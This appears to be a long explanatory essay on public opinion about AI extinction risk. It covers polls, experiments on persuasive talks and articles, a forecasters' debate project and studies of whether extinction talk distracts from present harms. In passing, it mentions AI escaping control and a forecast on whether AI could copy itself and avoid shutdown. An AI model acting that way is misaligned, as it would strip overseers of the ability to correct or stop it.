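Polls have found opposite age patterns. In Monmouth's January 2023 poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, compared with 46% of those under 35. Three months later, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 and older.

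The two pollsters recruited people differently, which may explain much of this. Monmouth telephoned a random sample, while YouGov used an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. In YouGov's extinction poll, young adults were also much more concerned than older ones about asteroids, acts of God and alien invasion, so their answers may not be strong evidence of concern about AI in particular.

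But young adults don't seem relaxed about AI in better samples either. An ABC News poll using a randomly recruited panel found that 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over, though the question covered every kind of harm.

**Party.** In AIPI's 2023 poll, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the human race. By October 2026, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. The questions again differ, so part of the new gap may come from asking about high risk instead of possibility. A real divergence is also plausible. President Trump supports fast development and has called the warnings a "hoax". Pew's September 2026 report led with the finding that Democrats are "now" more worried than Republicans, though the gap is modest, with 56% of Democrats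 and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited.

Women were more likely than men to be "very worried" in Monmouth's 2015 poll (20% compared with 12%), but the gap nearly disappears when the "somewhat worried" are added. Education made a larger difference, with 54% of people with no more than a high-school education worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. Zhang and Dafoe found that support for building high-level machine intelligence was higher among men (39%) than women (25%), and higher among people with programming experience. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that support for AI is lower among groups whose jobs are easier to automate, which would mean some of these differences reflect concern about work rather than extinction.

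**Use of technology.** In 2015 the people who relied most on computers worried least about AI ending humanity. In 2023 YouGov found the opposite pattern for use of AI, with 63% of regular users concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Using AI may alarm people, or people who are already alarmed may be curious about it. Younger adults may also be more likely both to use AI and to worry about it.

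In nearly all of the nine countries in the British government's survey, more than half of respondents worried about humans losing control of AI. The survey shows that the fear was common outside the United States by 2023, but not whether it has grown. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, based on a 2026 survey of 32 countries, reports that opinions about AI are changing more slowly than the technology, though its headline figures concern daily life and work.

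*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a study comparing American voters with AI experts. Both groups favoured regulation, but voters thought that risks to society as a whole were more likely and would do more damage. The public's median risk estimate in Rethink Priorities' survey was also higher than most of the researchers' medians in AI Impacts' surveys. The surveys covered different outcomes and periods, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

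### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues also surveyed elected officials in American counties, towns and townships. They asked the same questions of 524 officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, about six months before and after ChatGPT's release.

The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, an increase about three times as large as chance could readily produce in samples of that size. Agreement rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, but the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant in the researchers' model.

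Officials became keener on regulation, but their expectations of what AI would do did not change significantly. In both years combined, 83% thought it would increase surveillance and 69% that it would increase misinformation. The item closest to catastrophe was great-power war, which 56% thought AI would make more likely. ChatGPT may have made AI seem more urgent to officials without making it seem more dangerous. They may also have been following other politicians, since the number of AI bills in state legislatures rose more than fivefold in 2023.

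The survey can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings that followed it. The second round ran from 9 May to 20 June 2023, and the extinction statement came out on 30 May. Comparing officials who answered just before and just after that date might have given a rough estimate of the statement's effect. The officials in the two rounds were also different people, and 54% of them did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

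### Where extinction ranks, and whether it affects votes

Extinction from AI usually ranks low when polls list it with other dangers. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, AI was fifth of nine possible causes of human extinction by share of people concerned, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). In the October 2026 ABC poll, extinction was last among the harms from AI that people rated. The share seeing a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computers, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54% for greater inequality and 33% for extinction. A third is still a large share to see a high risk of the worst outcome on the list, and about the same share (34%) saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier.

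AI as a whole also ranks low when people name the country's most important problem. In a review of earlier surveys, AI Impacts put the share who called it the most important political issue below 1%. When Ipsos asked in August 2026, 22% of Americans named the economy and jobs, 13% threats to democracy and 11% corruption. AI was not among the listed results, so anyone who named it would be in the 7% who answered "other". Someone afraid of losing their job to AI would probably have chosen the economy, so the question measures concern about AI poorly, but it gives a fair idea of how few people put superintelligence first.

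AI was an issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, mainly because of jobs and data centres. In the October Reuters and Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. A majority (56%) wanted limits on building data centres, which neighbours blame for noise and higher electricity bills. Most Democrats (80%) and Republicans (61%) supported stricter regulation, and could have done so for any of these reasons.

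Neither party had gained much from this by October. In the ABC poll, 26% of Americans said they trusted the Democrats to handle AI, 19% said the Republicans, and 49% said neither.

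## What happens to beliefs when people hear the arguments

National polls can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the news, so some researchers have presented the argument to particular groups. They either asked people for their views before and after hearing it or compared their views with those of people who hadn't heard it.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

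About 180 people attended. Kestin and Soares received 129 anonymous responses before the talk and 113 after it, and could match 89 people who answered both times. For the main question, they adapted the general one from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, on the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, and they offered seven ranges instead of asking for a number.

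The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%.

The paper's abstract reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the effect look larger than it was. Those figures are the midpoints of two ranges, and the median can move up a range because a few people near the middle changed their answers. The mean is a better guide, though it is also rough, because an estimate that rose from 39% to 41% would have moved into a higher range and been counted as a 20-point increase.

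People who knew less about the subject moved further.

| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all, and the totals imply that this person moved up.)

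Familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the talk, so lower starting estimates do not explain why the newcomers moved further. Perhaps the others had already taken the arguments into account. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people surprised by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known very little. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to show a trend.

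### What 3,734 to 1 means

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise. A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. One hypothesis here is that anyone who changed their answer was equally likely to move up or down. The other is that they moved up at the rate that best fits the data, which is 29 out of 35, or about 83%. The calculation needs only the 35 people who moved:

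(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

A result of 29 moves up and 6 down is about 3,700 times as likely if people move up 83% of the time as if they move up half the time. This is strong evidence that the upward shift was not chance. However, Kestin and Soares chose the 83% rate after seeing the answers, and no other rate would have produced a higher ratio.

The figure of 3,734 is not the odds that the talk persuaded people, because the calculation doesn't account for why they changed their estimates. The result would be the same if all 29 had raised their estimates to please Soares. The calculation also leaves out the 54 people whose estimates didn't change, and it counts a change of one range the same as a change of five.

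Kestin and Soares accept that people may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates, but think the anonymous survey reduced it. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that their beliefs really changed. The correlation was weak (0.29), however, and a good speaker might also make an audience feel more confident temporarily.

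The study had no control group. Outside events probably had little effect, since people hear little news during an hour's talk. A control group would have been more useful for showing how much answers change when people are asked the same questions twice, and how an audience responds to any confident speaker with a frightening thesis. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he wrote the book, gave the talk and helped write the paper.

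The audience was also unusual. Before anyone had spoken, its mean estimate was about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023, although the assumption about unimpeded companies may explain some of the difference. Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement had little room to rise, and went from 93% before the talk to 96% after it. The share who strongly agreed had more room, and rose from 73% to 85%.

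### News stories and videos

Most people are more likely to come across the argument in a news story or video than at a Harvard lecture. In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory showed such items to 500 American and Dutch adults recruited through Prolific (described in Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*). Each of ten groups of 50 people saw one item. The American items included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a 500-word Vox article making the case, and videos featuring Elon Musk and the YouTube star PewDiePie. Three items came from Dutch newspapers.

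Before and after, participants answered the Observatory's open-ended question about causes of human extinction and estimated the probability that AI would cause it within a century. The mean probability rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On the open-ended question, an average of 40% of participants added AI or moved it higher on their list, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

The 40% is best read as a measure of how readily AI came to mind. Someone who has just watched a video about AI destroying humanity could name AI when asked for three causes of extinction without having changed any belief. It is more surprising that most people still didn't add AI to their list or move it up, even though very few had listed it beforehand.

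The scoring rule is also biased towards finding an effect. Georgiadis counted any rise as increased awareness and any fall as no effect. If 100 people answered carelessly, and 20 happened to place AI higher the second time and 20 lower, the result would be that the video had raised awareness in 20% of them. Vasco Grilo, who read the summary online, raised this objection about the probability question and suggested using the average change. Otto replied that the full paper also did so, and the rise from 13.5% to 20.3% does not have this problem.

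The differences between items are harder to interpret. With 50 people in a group, a share near one-half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The CNN report seemed especially effective, and one reader credited Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another reader pointed out that most of the clip was an interview with the writer James Barrat, while a CNBC article that was mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect. Because the items differed in speaker, length, format and argument, nobody can tell which of these made the difference.

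The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven items in April 2023. Its *AI X-Risk in the News* reports that a *Time* article by Yudkowsky raised the mean probability by 11 points, the most of any item, while a Fox News article and another *Time* piece each raised it by about 4 points. Mean concern, newly measured on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Items from outlets that participants trusted tended to do better, though seven items are too few to separate trust in the outlet from the quality of the article.

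The two rounds also give a little evidence about public awareness, because participants listed causes of extinction before seeing any material. About 6.9% named AI in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023. (The Observatory reports this as 178% growth, but the increase is 78%.) ChatGPT became famous between the rounds, and the first round included Dutch participants, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

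Neither round checked whether the changes lasted. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but applying that finding to this study is an assumption. The Observatory lists long-term effects as something still to investigate.

### Fear and hope

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, used a stronger design in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that powerful AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. One focused on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

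The frightening article raised risk perception the most. On a seven-point scale for the level of existential risk, 9% of its readers chose the highest answer, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose the lowest answer was about a third of the control group's. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development more than the others did.

All three articles raised support for regulating AI through a federal agency. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were not statistically significant. In Johanna's analysis, readers found the frightening article less credible, and support for regulation also depended on believing that regulation would work, which may explain why fear had no advantage. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain has less reason to back a new agency. But Johanna randomised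 the articles, not readers' emotions or how credible they found the text, so this explanation is less certain than the differences between readers and the control group.

Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some results are flukes. She also used only one article of each kind, so a better hopeful article might have changed the ranking. Demand effects are as possible here as in Field's experiment, despite the control group. Even so, her study is better evidence than the Observatory's that a short text can change answers, because people who read nothing about AI risk answered the same questions.

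### What people would act on

Campaigners need people to act, but someone can raise their estimate of the risk of extinction by seven points and never think about it again. Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction are bad at getting people to act, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

The paper gives three psychological reasons. People dismiss reminders of death to protect themselves. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. They also engage more with things they can connect to their own lives, and a parent can connect more easily with a story about a teenager harmed by a chatbot than with one about molecular machines. In the Google search data the paper uses, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 extinction statement,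 while news of teenage suicides linked to chatbots in 2025 produced a large rise in searches about those deaths and about regulating AI.

Trippenbach and his colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The studies of talks and articles count somewhat against the first mechanism. If people simply dismissed messages about death, their estimates should not have risen at Harvard or among Johanna's readers, though people may accept a message and still avoid acting on it. Another difficulty is that the paper's examples of successful mobilisation include *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. They reply that nuclear war was less abstract, since people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of other cities.

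To test messages directly, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the message in each set that was most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that was least likely to. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

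The jobs theme scored best, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health ranked lower, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Scores of this kind only rank the themes against each other, so they don't show whether any of the 18 messages made people want to sign a petition. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about it. The mental health theme lost most of its points because of one odd message about a chatbot that had been a good therapist, and another writer might have written a better message about extinction.

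The survey measured what people thought would move them rather than their actual behavior. In the paper's focus groups, participants cared deeply about work but rarely connected it with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore score highest in the survey and still lead people to retrain rather than protest.

The researchers are from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which do campaigning, communication and policy work. They have a professional interest in messages that mobilise people and in selling a strategy. But they accept that AI might cause extinction and want laws against it, so the result is awkward for their side, which makes it somewhat more believable. It also fits the polls in which people worry less about extinction than about jobs.

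### Forecasters who argued for months

People who hear a talk or read an article have little time to think about it, so their answers might change with more study. The Forecasting Research Institute gave people months to consider the arguments in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They estimated various risks to humanity and had incentives to persuade one another.

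*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of debate and millions of words. The largest disagreement was about AI. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction because of AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had not really encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. The institute designed a second project partly to test this objection. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, which in April and May 2023 brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics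 were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended or approved the concerned participants.

The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

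| Chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an almost total collapse lasting a million years. This is narrower than Bostrom's concept because it excludes survival under the permanent control of machines.

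The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public were beginning to take the danger seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a recent public statement by leading figures in the field, almost certainly the 2023 extinction statement. The warning made this participant less worried because it suggested that people might act in time. The statement could have looked like a failure in a poll that recorded only the lower estimate.

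Four sceptics lowered their estimates and five raised them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. This is why the group's median rose slightly while its mean fell.

### Why they stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. The simplest was that the two sides had not understood each other. At the end of the project, each participant listed the best arguments for both sides, and the lists matched well. For example, both sides could explain the arguments that killing everyone is hard and that nobody knows how to give a powerful AI the right goals.

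A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned side's case left out the first argument that side had listed, that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics thought extinction was the outcome that required a long series of unlikely steps, and someone who thinks this of survival instead will start from a very different probability of extinction. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But participants had spent up to 100 hours on the project, so ignorance of the arguments is not a good explanation for such a wide gap between the two sides' estimates.

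The second possibility was that the two sides expected different things to happen soon. If so, they should have been able to name an event before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. They considered about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

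Sceptics and concerned participants both thought that AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or another severe harm, such as a collapse in population or well-being, within the next thousand years, compared with 40% from the concerned side. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. A poll about this century would count these sceptics among the people who dismiss the danger, though several called their own estimates worryingly high.

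Finally, the two sides disagreed about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One commenter on the institute's summary thought this difference might come from the subject rather than personality, because anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

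The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was closer to the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted than anything they had in 2023, so asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile.

Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Karnofsky had changed his mind for a similar reason after *Superintelligence* came out. An argument may influence people more by persuading colleagues they respect than by persuading them directly, and studies in which people read a text alone would miss that effect.

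The Forecasting Research Institute published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), in the journal *Risk Analysis*. It has also begun to check the tournament's short-term predictions, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's short-term accuracy was not linked to their estimates of existential risk. The results so far therefore can't show which side should have changed its view.

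### Why more argument produced less change

| Study | Audience | What they received | Control group | Change | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | 500 Americans and Dutch | One article or video | No | Mean estimate up 6.8 points | Straight afterwards |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 350 Americans | One article or video | No | Mean estimate up about 4 to 11 points | Straight afterwards |
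| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | One article | Yes, randomised | Highest risk rating 7 points more common (frightening article) | After reading |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | About an hour | No | Mean estimate up 6.4 points | Same evening |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 22 forecasters and experts | A median of 31 or 80 hours | No | Sceptical median up 0.02 points, concerned median down 5 | End of the eight-week project |

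Differences between the audiences probably explain why, in the table, a short video changed people's minds more than 80 hours of study did. The institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and most had already spent months on the question. Many of the people on Prolific had probably made up their first number a minute earlier, and such a number is easy to revise. The Harvard results fit this explanation, since the people who had heard least changed their views most. Field's short reading test fits it too, since experts barely changed theirs.

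The size of the measured change also depends on the scale. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled their estimate, but would show no change in the Harvard survey, which groups all answers below 5% together.

People who change their answers easily may change them back just as easily. Except for the forecasters' project, which collected final answers after eight weeks, these studies measured people's views right after they heard the argument. Anders's classroom study presented the argument over a longer time but had no comparison group. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have run larger randomised experiments, but these tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. The studies are good evidence that hearing the argument can raise a newcomer's stated estimate for a short time, but not that the increase lasts.

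### What a trial of a book would need

None of these studies tested a whole book, which most people read alone over many hours. A randomised trial of *Superintelligence* would be difficult mainly because it would need so many people.

Suppose that 50% of people would agree that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that the book would raise this to 55%. The researchers want 80% power, meaning that if the rise is real, they have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, the number needed in each group is:

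n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,565

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.842 from the 80% power, and 0.525 is the average of the two shares. The trial would need about 1,570 people per group, or a little over 3,100 in total. Groups of 300, which Johanna would have had if she divided her participants equally, could reliably detect only a rise of about 11 points or more on such a question.

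But many people given the book would never read it. If only 30% did, and the book had no effect on the rest, agreement in the whole group would rise by 1.5 points instead of 5. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a difference 3.3 times smaller requires about 11 times as many people. The trial would then need about 17,400 people per group and the same number of copies of the book.

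The comparison has to include everyone who received the book, even those who didn't read it. Leaving them out would bring back self-selection, and nobody knows which members of the other group would have finished the book.

Researchers would need fewer participants if they asked everyone the same question at the start. If people's first and last answers had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answers would cut the required sample roughly in half. But if a fifth of participants never answered the final survey, each group would have to start with about 21,800 people instead of 17,400. Giving the comparison group a different book, and hiding the question about AI among many others, would help reduce demand effects.

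A long article would be far cheaper to test than the book. If 90% of the people assigned to it read it, and it was as persuasive as the book, about 1,930 people per group would be enough.

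## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to extinction by AI lowers concern about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource in 2007, and some of the scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2020 worried that stories about superintelligence distract people from pressing issues. After the warnings of spring 2023, this became one of the most common objections to talk of extinction. Critics often claim that such talk also diverts research money, newspaper space and legislators' time, but those claims need separate evidence.

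### What the critics claim

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial against "doomsday talk". AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces its two main complaints. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The second is that company executives and technologists dominate the discussion while other communities are left out. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told *Nature* that letters by industry leaders limit who counts as an expert. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), the editors asked governments to invite researchers who study AI's harms, and people from the communities most at risk, to meetings such as the then-upcoming British summit on AI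 safety.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that corporate laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They list harms that AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care. Bender told the BBC in 2026 that companies want people to look away from environmental destruction and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*. Evidence about companies' motives does not establish whether anyone's attention has shifted, because a company could try to distract people and fail, or distract them without meaning to.

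*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Blake Richards and three other AI researchers, says that talk of extinction might distract the public, regulators and AI researchers from present harms. It suggests this could happen because institutions have limited attention and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

Critics writing about the Global South ask who decides which danger is the worst. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that which danger seems worst depends on culture. They list the paperclip machine as one "worst case" among several, and describe a more realistic one, in which rich Western countries and companies write the rules for AI and poorer countries have to live under them. Their complaint is more about power than distraction. But if they are right, a summit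 could spend plenty of time on immediate harms and still choose the ones that matter most to people in California.

### Two replies

Price replies to *Nature* that a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail in cold weather, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that a technology that might kill everyone should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which he says has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Anyone who wants to set the danger aside would have to show that it is extremely improbable, and he doubts that *Nature*'s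 editors had the expertise to do so.

One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". The strength of this reply depends on how much one trusts those probabilities, which can change greatly with the format of the question. His principle also does not answer the distraction hypothesis, because a danger that deserves attention can still draw it away from other problems.

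The second reply is that the two concerns support each other. Price thinks institutions can study both, and adds that decisions made now may limit what people can do later. In the *TIME* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. Richards and his co-authors agree that work on present concerns can counter longer-term risks, though they take this as a reason to talk about the present concerns. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) concedes that removing bias from training data may do nothing to stop a machine from escaping control.

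### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

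1. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.
2. Each participant saw five headlines about catastrophic risks, five about immediate harms or five about benefits. A control group saw no headlines.
3. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits.

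In Study 1, participants rated capability, meaning how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this mixed up two things, so in Study 2 participants separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three ratings.

The table shows how the ratings of people who read the catastrophic headlines differed from those of the control group. The adjusted P values account for the large number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

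| What people rated | Study and scale | Difference in points | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
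| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the differences in the last seven rows would be negative. Six are positive, though only one of those is clearly larger than chance would explain after the adjustment.

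The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, equivalent to two readers in five each lowering their rating by a point. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold, but 0.049 would have been almost the same evidence. A better reason to doubt the fall is that it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Still, chance does not easily explain the gap between the two results. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. Either difference might have contributed to the gap. The gap could also be due to chance, since with this many results a few are bound to look odd.

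### How large an effect the experiments exclude

The figures for impact in the table allow a rough estimate of how large an effect Study 3 could have missed, a question that also arose with Field's reading test. A P value of 0.45 puts the estimate of 0.11 points about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146. The 95% confidence interval is then 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or about −0.2 to +0.4 points.

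The same calculation gives a range of about −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood, and −0.1 to +0.4 for capability on the ten-point scale. Study 3 is therefore hard to reconcile with an average fall of much more than 0.2 points, equivalent to one reader in five lowering their rating by a point, but it can't exclude a smaller fall. In Study 2, the range for impact is entirely below zero. At its widest, it runs from about −0.7 to −0.1.

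The paper's title says that these narratives "do not distract", but its results section more accurately reports no "consistent evidence" that they do. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. A less careful LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

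Participants answered right after reading the headlines once, whereas a newspaper reader might see similar stories every week for years. Comparing them with people who read nothing also misses part of the critics' argument. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about biased software, readers lose whatever concern the second story would have raised. Measuring that loss would require comparing people who read catastrophic headlines with people who read about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but they do not report this comparison in the text.

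A rating also doesn't show which risks people would prioritize or act on. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and invited people to sign a petition in their earlier studies, but they based their test of distraction on the three ratings. Their participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms. This is strange if the statements described anything like the end of humanity, and it suggests that some people did not take "impact" literally.

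Participants in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also found that messages about concrete harms, such as lost jobs, did better than messages about extinction. If most people already find extinction less pressing, a few headlines about it are unlikely to distract them from other harms.

### Money and searches

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, takes the experiments as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. It does not extend this conclusion to funding, regulation or the choice of experts. Little research has measured distraction in those areas.

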